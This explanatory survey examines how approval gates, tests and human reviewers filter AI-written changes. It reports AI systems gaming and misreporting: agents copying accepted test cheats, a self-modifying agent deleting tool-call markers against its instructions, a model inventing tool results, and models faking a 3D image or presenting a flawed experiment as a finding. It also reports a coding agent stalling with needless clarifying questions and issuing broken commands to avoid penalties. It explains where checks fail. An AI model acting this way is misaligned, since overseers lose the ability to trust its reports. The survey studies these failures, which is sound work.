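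The social media results are clearer but contradict each other. For Qwen, the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% as engagement increased. In one example, a trained model raised a bombing's death toll from the reported 78 to 80. For Llama, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although its posts also became more popular. Results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people demographic profiles instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns still increased on average, but disinformation in campaigns did not. El and Zou note that real audiences might be stricter because they can check claims elsewhere and punish made-up ones.

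### Real users as judges

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on its users' verdicts. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

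0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor's newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model seems mainly to have learned from the approvals when to suggest nothing. Cursor's method is adaptation, because it changes the model itself. Cursor could instead have used filtering, which leaves the model unchanged and hides suggestions that users are likely to reject, as its developers believe GitHub Copilot did in 2022.

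Cursor also trains Composer, an agent for longer coding tasks, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it for regressions. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

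But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training data originally left out any example in which the agent issued a broken command, so the agent began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The developers changed the reward in both cases. Both tricks show a proposer adapting to its gate's weaknesses, but neither made bad code look good.

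The Composer team argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the judges are people who need working code. That holds for faults that users notice. Users don't complain about a fault they haven't noticed, so it stays in the codebase and would count as a success on both measures above.

### Learning from approval without training

A proposer can also learn from approval while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. A language model's output depends on its context, which is all the text it has been given. If the context includes earlier proposals and the gate's verdicts on them, those verdicts can change the next proposal.

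Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each programming problem came with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by breaking the rules.

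In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs. The record usually showed whether each program had passed the tests and been accepted. In the first team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat later cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of this effect came from agents knowing how the gate worked. When Vaid told agents working alone that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Among agents that were not told this and had an empty team record, 4 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most, cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one.

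In many revert-and-approve loops, a single proposer reads a log of its own earlier attempts. The condition in Vaid closest to this setup presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents cheated. All 84 cheated when the same code was presented as a teammate's work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against later cheating. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. An agent can learn from the verdict whether the gate allows a trick, but the code beside it still shows how the trick works. Autoresearch's log of failed ideas is a milder case because it describes the ideas without keeping their code. Vaid did not test whether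 deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

Seeing a cheat marked as accepted also outweighed advice. After an honest teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% cheated if it was labeled "accepted".

These rates come from an unusually harsh situation in which no honest program could pass. They also varied greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater led 11% of agents to cheat in the first round and 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

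### When accepted cheats crowd out honest work

Something similar happened, without being planned, among 100 Google DeepMind agents writing mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

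Such incidents are poor evidence of how strongly cheating spreads, because the agents that come across a cheat may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. Vaid's main comparisons avoid this problem because the experimenter chose which agents saw a cheat.

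In real loops, honest work can pass as well. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when cheats become more common in that case. Each agent reads k accepted programs as examples and writes new ones, and the accepted ones become examples for the next agent. Let x be the share of cheats among accepted programs, θ the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among its k examples, and u the chance that it passes when it has seen none. While x is small, an agent sees a cheat with a chance of about kx. About kθx of all attempts then produce a new cheat, while about u pass honestly. The share of cheats among the next accepted programs is therefore about

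(kθ/u) · x.

Suppose agents read five examples and θ is 10%. If they solve 80% of problems honestly, each round multiplies the share of cheats by about 0.6, and cheating dies out. If they solve only 20% honestly, each round multiplies the share by 2.5 until cheats are no longer rare. So claim (b) can be true of a loop even when neither the gate nor the model's weights change, if honest solutions are rare enough.

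Hu and colleagues started chains of agents with programs from small models that had learned during training to trick the test software. The later agents had not been trained this way. Across all tasks, cheats generally became a smaller share of the solutions as honest ones accumulated. On tasks that the agents could solve honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in one set of chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

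In those chains, comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next. The tests did not evaluate comments, so the gate cannot have selected them directly. Agents probably copied a cheat more readily when it came with a good excuse, and so acted as a second gate. Without any further training, the programs came to look better to a reader while still failing to solve the problem.

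How readily a model copies a cheat depends heavily on the situation. With ten examples from one of the sources, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models cheated and the one Claude model did not. Both results can be right, since the models and the cheats were different. GPT-5.5 also cheated more often after its first attempt. When it failed and could revise its program using the error report, it cheated in up to 25% of cases with the same source.

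### What carries over to loops with fixed weights

Loops like autoresearch do not retrain their proposer, so the results of Wen and colleagues apply to them only indirectly. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 questions and 2,165 programming problems for reinforcement learning. Slight shifts in style, such as fewer helper functions, can build up over that many examples. An agent probably can't learn such shifts by trial and error from a log with a few dozen verdicts, but it can copy a trick it reads there, and in Vaid's experiments one example was often enough.

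Lessons learned from context are also easier to lose. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were given a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, they cheated on the second problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. If a loop starts each round in a new session, much of what agents learned from the gate should therefore be lost, unless the trick survives in the code or in detailed notes.

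A proposer with fixed weights may still have learned from approval earlier, because developers commonly use RLHF before they release a model. It could then write convincing but wrong proposals from the first round. The gate would approve some of them without changing the model, and their share of the approved changes would depend on how often the model proposes them and how often the gate approves them compared with correct ones. When a company uses the loop's approvals to train the next version, as Cursor does, the loop both filters proposals and trains the proposer.

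None of these experiments combines a human gate with a proposer whose weights stay fixed. In the 2024 study, people judged models that training had changed. Vaid's agents learned mostly from an automatic test, and their cheats were so easy to recognise that an AI reviewer caught nearly all of them. To test the question directly, researchers could give some agents a log of one person's real verdicts and others the same log with the verdicts shuffled. Reviewers who did not know which log an agent had read would then judge its later proposals, and the researchers would compare how many faulty proposals the reviewers approved from each group.

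## What the logs of self-modifying agents show

Several research groups have run loops in which an agent with fixed weights rewrites its own harness. No person approves the changes, but the logs record what each one repaired and what it broke, so researchers can check afterwards which changes the gate kept.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system lets a coding agent rewrite its own code, then scores the new version on a programming benchmark.

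The first agent is a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The system keeps an archive of agents and runs for 80 rounds.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children so far.
2. Usually, it draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A second model reads the log of that failure and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
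3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then 50 more if it does well enough. The strongest agents attempt 200.
5. The child enters the archive if it still works, meaning that it runs and can edit code.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, a reanalysis of the system's public logs, gives the rule for step 1. The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

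σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is its score, c is its number of children, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If two agents have equally many children, one that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%.

This gate is looser than the one in autoresearch. A child that scores worse than its parent still enters the archive, but it is unlikely to have many descendants. The score has most of its effect in step 1.

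On SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The accepted changes included a tool that replaces selected text instead of the whole file, and a routine that attempts a task several times and picks the best result.

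Much of the gain was real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although its run had never used that benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original harness. Transfer was weaker for the agent that evolved on Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the first agent.

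### A perfect score from deleted markers

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a different goal. When its context grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever it ran a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point for avoiding imitations and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to the model. The system averaged these scores over three tasks and ran for 150 rounds.

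One agent reached 1.67 points by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried ways to remove invented output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The checker then found no markers in the model's text, but the problem of invented output remained.

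A hurried reviewer might well have approved this edit, because a comment in the new code, "Use structured format instead of text markers", sounds like routine tidying. Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether the agent meant to defeat the check. Its intent doesn't affect selection, because an agent with a perfect score is likely to become a parent however it got that score.

The agent could not see the checking functions while it edited itself. This kind of hacking occurred more often when the functions were visible, though Zhang and colleagues give no rates. Hiding the functions was not enough here because they relied on evidence from code that the agent could edit.

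### Edits that break almost as much as they fix

Each edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one of the parent's failures. Because step 2 picks that failure at random, it is easy to test whether the edit tends to fix it. If the chosen failure has no influence on the edit, the child should fix that task no more often than any of its parent's other failures. The biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used similar reasoning in 1943 to test whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus that kills them.

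The logs contain 145 edits suitable for this test, from the main system and two simplified variants. For each edit, He calculated the share of the parent's failures that the child fixed. These shares add up to 16.4, the number of chosen failures that the children should fix by chance. They fixed 12, or 8.3%, compared with 11.6% of the other failures, a difference within the range of chance. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage for the chosen failure, so a large effect is unlikely.

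The feedback may still have been useful. The system prompted for general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every failure would not help more with the failure chosen as feedback. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, a tool for editing a range of lines.

But the edits did not help much on average either. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

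Selection could have turned such edits into a steep rise. A simulation used He's estimates of the noise and the real spread, gave every edit an average effect of zero, and chose parents by the system's own rules. The median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run, and 90% of the simulated runs ended between 37% and 65%. Because the estimates came from the same runs, this match shows that selection would have been enough to produce the rise, but it doesn't rule out other contributions.

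One of the simplified variants supports the same interpretation without a simulation. It always edited the latest working agent, regardless of its score, and over 80 rounds its best score rose only from 20% to 23.3%.

Other proposers can respond to the failure they see. He had a small model, Qwen3-4B, revise its own instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The model then got that question right in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the revisions lowered the total score by 19 points on average, because they fixed about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers. Many had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of the answers. Only 4 of the 27 revisions scored higher than the original instructions, so a revision can fix the question it was meant to fix and still be a bad change overall.

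### The gate decides what improvement means

If edits are neutral on average, the gate determines which qualities accumulate. A proposer that mostly produced real improvements would partly make up for a poor gate, but when edits are a wide mix of good and bad, the loop will improve whatever the score rewards. In the main runs, the score rewarded fixing bugs, and scores on unfamiliar tasks rose too. In the run on invented tool calls, it rewarded a log without markers. AIDE² relied on the same principle when it kept rewrites according to a hidden grade.

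The logs give little support to claim (c), that the proposer learns from the gate to produce false passes. Agents with higher scores did not make better edits, and the average change in score fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. However, on SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working child when each agent edited itself, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. From the first half of the run to the second, this share rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the first agent as editor. The archive's one strict requirement is that an agent can run and edit code, so the self-editing agents may have adapted to the gate in a harmless way. The first agent may also have found the later, heavily altered code harder to edit.

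### Rules that fix one failure and cause another

The Darwin Gödel Machine adds up successes, so an edit that fixes seven tasks and breaks six counts as progress. A gate can instead check for regressions, which are failures in something that used to work.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes new rules for its own behaviour as it works. After a failure, it drafts a rule in plain language. A gate that the agent cannot edit then replays up to five recorded sessions with the rule in force: up to three with the same kind of failure, and up to two "protected cases", in which at least some of the scores were good. Scores run from 0 to 1. The gate keeps the rule if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions and no score in any replayed session falls by that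 much.

Over 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate decided on 803 of them by replay, keeping 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not fixed the failure that prompted them, and the other 211 had fixed it but damaged something else. So a third of the 631 rules that fixed their original failure did damage that the gate detected. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211.

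The true share could be higher, because two protected cases cover very little. If a rule harms one in ten of the things an agent used to do well, two cases chosen at random will both miss the harm 81% of the time. Some of the 420 accepted rules therefore probably did similar damage outside the protected cases.

It could also be lower, because the agents behave differently between runs and AI judges supply many of the scores. With up to five sessions and several scores for each, the gate may make about twenty comparisons per rule. If each score had a 2% chance of dropping by 0.05 through noise alone, the gate would reject a third of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

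Replay was impractical for command-line tasks because it meant rebuilding the whole environment. The gate instead checked the next three sessions and kept a rule if the failure became less frequent. When there was no history to compare with, it treated the previous failure rate as 100%, so one session without the failure was enough to keep the rule. If the failure really happens half the time, a useless rule then has an 87.5% chance of passing. The gate rejected no rules in the four runs on these tasks.

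### Damage that accumulates

Rules that pass separately may not work well together. In five of the 16 runs, Tayebati and colleagues compared the agent with an unmodified one as it accumulated rules. One run showed a clear decline, from a lead of 0.017 over the unmodified agent to a deficit of 0.016, as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too much text to attend to.

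The system also had a guard that retested the whole set of rules on recorded cases. The guard reacted only if a score in one of those cases fell by at least 0.05, but this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

One run is weak evidence, however. With five runs, the chance of seeing at least one trend this strong by luck is about 10%, and three of the five trends pointed upwards. The modified agent also had a higher average score than the unmodified one in all 16 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. The gate's contribution is unknown, because no run kept every proposed rule without testing it.

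A stricter ban on regressions did not prevent the problem in another system. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI models read the logs, propose edits to a harness and review those edits. An automatic check then rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent had solved. The agent attempts each task twice, and one success counts as solving it.

In one run, the agent handled customer service for a telecom company and had to follow the company's rules. Over five rounds, the loop accepted five edits, each adding a reminder. The success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7%. The AI reviewer detected that all five edits were of the same type but approved a sixth. The success rate fell to 80.7% because the reminders had begun to conflict. Two rounds later, after the loop had replaced the reminders with a structural change, the rate was 99.1%.

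The reviewer had relied on the track record of the earlier edits, which had made 41 of the 45 repairs predicted for them. But that record covered only the tasks an edit was supposed to fix, not any damage to other tasks.

Allowing two attempts per task helped conceal the damage. If an agent succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, it solves the task within two attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If p starts at 95% and each of five edits lowers it by 5 points, it ends at 70%, but the chance that the task counts as solved falls only from 99.8% to 91%. The loop also ignored changes of up to 5% in the number of solved tasks from one round to the next.

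The same gate allowed a larger decline on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the success rate fell from 73.8% to 49.5% after 15 rounds. *HarnessX*'s main results report each run's best score, so they list this run as a gain of zero instead of a loss of 24 points. When the loop kept several versions of the harness, each for a different group of tasks, it finished at 87.4%. None of these runs had a held-out test, so the gains may be overstated.

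### Luck, unseen damage and gaming

An accepted change can be bad because it passed by luck, damaged something the gate did not check, or gamed the check. Of these three problems, the logs contain the clearest evidence of damage.

In the telecom run, the harm from some accepted edits emerged only later, and the 211 rejected rules show how easily a local repair can cause harm elsewhere.

Luck is harder to identify from a log, because most systems test each version only once, and showing that a particular edit was lucky would require testing it again. The variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine without selection gives a rough estimate of the noise. If its edits had no real effect, all the variation in its scores was noise, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The main run's standard deviation of 7.2 then implies a real spread of about 6.4. By the shrinkage formula, close to 80% of a measured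 gain in that run was real, so luck made the edits look better than they were but can't account for most of the rise.

Gaming appears in two of these systems. One case is the agent that deleted the markers, and the other, from *HarnessX*, is less clear-cut. The existing tool for reading web pages had been returning blank text for Wikipedia, and an edit added one that worked. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. In most of the newly solved tasks the agent had actually retrieved the information, but in some it had exploited regularities in the format that the scoring program accepted. The loop detected this a round later from the agent's step-by-step records and restricted the tool. Both cases were found by inspecting what the agents had done, so others may have gone unnoticed.

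These logs support claim (a), that false passes get through, but do not establish claim (b), that the share of false passes grows, because nobody measured that share round by round. There are signs that good ideas ran out, which would raise the share. In one *HarnessX* run on simulated household tasks, the share of predicted repairs that came true fell from 80% in round 3 to zero in round 7.

### Useful edits that the gate rejects

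A loop normally doesn't retest the edits it discards, so its log doesn't show how many false rejections it made. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted them in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* by retesting every edit, including those the gate had rejected.

They generated 288 edits to the harness of an agent that solves data-science programming problems. The gate tested each edit on 48 problems and required strong statistical evidence that gains on problems the agent had failed added at least 5 points to its overall score, and that losses on problems it had solved did not exceed 50%. For the retest, the agent attempted each of 56 other problems three times, both with and without the edit. By the retest estimates, 95 edits met the target for gains and kept the average change on previously solved problems within 50 points. The gate had adopted two edits, both among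 these 95.

The gate thus avoided obvious false passes but rejected 93 edits that seemed to qualify. Some of these may not have been useful, because the target allowed so much change on solved problems that an edit could meet it and still make the agent worse overall. Some may also have qualified by luck. The gate adopted none of the 26 edits that met a stricter target, which required gains of at least 10 points and an average change of at most 25.

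At least one rejected edit was clearly good, raising the agent's successes from 56 to 89 out of 168 attempts. In the gate's test, the agent had solved 7 of the 48 problems it had previously failed, a gain of 14.6 points. But the lower confidence limit was 3.8 points, short of the required 5. By the same calculation, the edit would have needed 9 newly solved problems to pass. Cai and colleagues had picked this edit and two others for closer study because all three had done well in an earlier retest. The other two did not meet the target with the same statistical certainty.

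Testing also becomes more demanding as an agent improves. Let u be the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one, and Z its failure rate. Cai and colleagues consider gates that accept a harmful edit at most one time in eight and a good one at least half the time. They prove that, in the worst case, such a gate needs an average of at least

Z / (10u)

test runs. The minimum itself is small: with Z at 50% and u at 1 point, it is only five runs. What matters more is that it doubles each time the gap halves. If a loop keeps the same testing budget throughout, its late decisions will tend to be less reliable than its early ones.

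## What human reviewers see and what they approve

No person judged the edits in those logs. In ordinary software projects, a maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes, usually decides whether to accept a pull request. How well this review works depends on two rates from the formula for false passes: t, the chance that the reviewer accepts a change that improves the target, and f, the chance that the reviewer accepts one that does not. Researchers have estimated t for careful reviewers but know less about f, because measuring it requires changes with known faults.

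### Code review before AI agents

Much of the research on reviewers dates from before AI agents wrote code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises it. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the defects found in industrial and student code reviews. Most affected how easy the code was to understand and change rather than what the program visibly did. Beller and colleagues (2014) reported a similar pattern in two open-source projects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviews at Microsoft spread knowledge of the code and produced alternative solutions, and that reviewers struggled most to understand a change in its context.

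These studies count the problems reviewers raised, so they don't show how often reviewers miss functional faults. If a reviewer makes three remarks about naming and one about a bug, the code may have contained one bug or ten.

Other studies in Farrag's summary suggest when reviewers do worse. In 2015, Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments rose over a reviewer's first year and fell as a change touched more files. Defects after release were more common when review coverage was low or when a high share of reviewers had no expertise in the part of the program they were reviewing. These are correlations, and a neglected part of a program might have both poor reviews and more defects.

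Reviewers with these habits select mostly for readability. Maintainers have good reason to want readable code, since they have to maintain it, but a readable change can still fail to work.

### Maintainers compared with tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study comparing automatic tests with review by the software's maintainers as gates for the same changes. AI agents had written the changes while attempting tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for faulty tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Together they covered 95 of the tasks.

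The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. Those 31 covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of them, so the tests mostly weren't rejecting good work.

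The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of each project restored to its state at the time of the issue. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, which the agents had not been prompted to write. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the changes had passed a test-based grader. The maintainers earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

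On average, about 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, but only about 21% passed and would also have been approved by the maintainers. The maintainers would therefore have approved a little under 40% of the changes that passed.

Some of those refusals depend more on the reviewer than on the change. To find out how many, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treats this as the best score an AI could reasonably get and divides the agents' results by it. After this adjustment, roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

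### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. The most serious was that the change did not fix the issue or had bugs of its own. In other cases, the change fixed the issue but broke something else. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as code that was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two kinds are false passes of the tests, and they confirm that people catch functional faults that a test suite misses. Whether the third kind is a false pass depends on the target. A verbose fix works today, so a user with the bug would want it, but a maintainer who has to read it next year might not.

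The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more often than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more changes that passed the tests without doing what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 gained few further acceptances, though many of its attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

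If newer models were getting better at passing tests faster than at satisfying maintainers, the automatic gate would become less useful over time. In METR's main estimate, the maintainers' acceptance rate did rise more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year with a standard error of 5.5. But when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the difference was reversed. The study is therefore weak evidence about trends. It also compares successive models, whereas claim (b) is about successive rounds of one loop.

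### How noisy the gate is

Maintainers refused about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. On average, though, they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being ready, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been about final details, on which competent people can differ. The projects' standards may also have changed since the original merge, and the maintainers had less information than the original reviewers because they didn't have the usual automatic checks.

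If t is 68%, a loop with this gate rejects about one good change in three. Resubmitting rejected changes recovers many of the good ones, but because the gate is noisy, it also gets more bad ones through. If the gate accepts a bad change 20% of the time and judges each submission independently, a good change is 3.4 times as likely as a bad one to pass on a single try. With two tries, a good change passes 90% of the time and a bad one 36%, so the ratio falls to 2.5.

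METR's adjustment also rests on an assumption about f, which the study did not measure. Let a be the share of changes that the maintainers accepted, and q the share that were really as good as the human-written ones. Then a = qt + (1 − q)f, so

q = (a − f) / (t − f).

Dividing by 68% is equivalent to setting f to zero, which means assuming that maintainers never accept a bad change. With a at 37.5%, q is then about 55%. It would be 47% if maintainers accepted 10% of bad changes, and 36% if they accepted 20%. The estimate of "roughly half" may therefore be too favorable to the agents.

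The baseline is also uncertain. With only 47 changes, a measured rate of 68% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%. If f is zero, q could then be as high as 69% or as low as 47%. METR notes that its margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers probably did better in the study than they would in a busy project, because they were paid to read carefully and the changes were small. The human-written fixes in METR's sample altered about 17 lines on average, whereas Lütke's reviewer at Shopify had to judge 93 commits at once. The study also put the agents at a disadvantage, because each had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems.

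### Work from newer models

The newest model METR studied dates from 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has hand-graded work by models from late 2026. The tasks come from Epoch's own daily business, so most are not pull requests, but the graders know what acceptable work looks like.

In the October round, six models each got one attempt at each of 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They had a workspace and about as much context as a new employee would get, but no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because an employee's work at that level would have been sent back.

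Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's benchmark index. As in METR's study, high automatic scores did not guarantee work that people would accept. But the standard is strict, and METR's 68% suggests that good human work would not always meet it either.

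Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

### Faults that do not show on the page

In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues recognised that the set-up was flawed. A reader who saw only the written conclusion could easily have approved it, because the result looked interesting and they had no reason to doubt it.

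*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, describes a similar case from freelance work, in which GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a 3D design. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry. An AI judge that can't reliably operate the design software won't do this, so the Center for AI Safety argues that such judges share the limitations of the AI workers they grade. A human client in a hurry might not open the file either.

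In both cases, the evidence of the fault was outside the part of the work that a reviewer sees first. Sometimes even the complete code is not enough to reveal a fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Five of the functions were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. An insurance function, for example, divided annual premiums by 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days. An aircraft function called for maintenance only when a plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although reaching either limit should have been enough.

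Nothing in the aircraft function looks odd to someone who doesn't know the rule. Four models from three families reviewed the functions, and detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. A tax function that applied one flat rate instead of brackets was easier to catch because the mistake was visible in the arithmetic. Five functions are a very small sample, and none of the reviewers were human. But a human reviewer who doesn't know the convention has the same problem, and reading the code more slowly would not help.

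The closest thing to a measurement of f for people comes from the 2024 experiment on training by approval, in which students approved 30% of wrong programs before the training and 48% after it. If half of all proposals are good and t is 68%, those values of f would make 30% to 41% of the approved changes false passes. This estimate is rough because it combines a study of students with a study of maintainers.

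### Agent pull requests in real projects

All of these reviewers knew that they were there to judge. To see what happens when nobody is paying for careful reviews, researchers use AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five AI coding agents submitted on GitHub. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) uses the November 2025 release, which has 932,791 pull requests. The paper compares the 33,596 that include comments, reviews and other details to 6,618 pull requests by people.

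They described each pull request by 64 features in six families and fitted a statistical model to predict whether a project merged it. They measured each family's importance by how much explanatory power the model loses without it, as a percentage of the full model's total. The percentages do not add up to 100% because the families overlap.

| Family of features | Human pull requests | Agent pull requests |
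|---|---|---|
| Submitter | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| Reviews and discussion | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Repository | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Size of change and commits | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Description | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Links to issues | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Who submits a change is a far better predictor of whether it gets merged than anything about the change itself. Most of that predictive power comes from one feature, whether the submitter also closed the pull request. For human pull requests, the odds of merging were about 219 times as high when the submitter closed the request as when someone else did, and for agent pull requests they were 5,419 times as high.

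Those ratios are less informative than they look. Only someone with the right to merge can merge their own pull request, and such people rarely submit work they intend to reject. Pull requests that were still open also counted as unmerged, which probably inflates the ratios further.

Of the merged agent pull requests, 77.5% were merged by their own submitter, compared with 57.6% of the human ones. Yoshioka and colleagues warn that this may limit independent oversight. It doesn't mean that agents approved their own work, because many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project, as Farrag points out. GitHub doesn't show how much of the code that developer read before submitting it.

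The description family accounts for less than 1% of the explanatory power, which suggests that reviewers may not be easily swayed by presentation. This evidence is limited because the family's features mostly measure length, such as the number of characters, and a persuasive description can be short.

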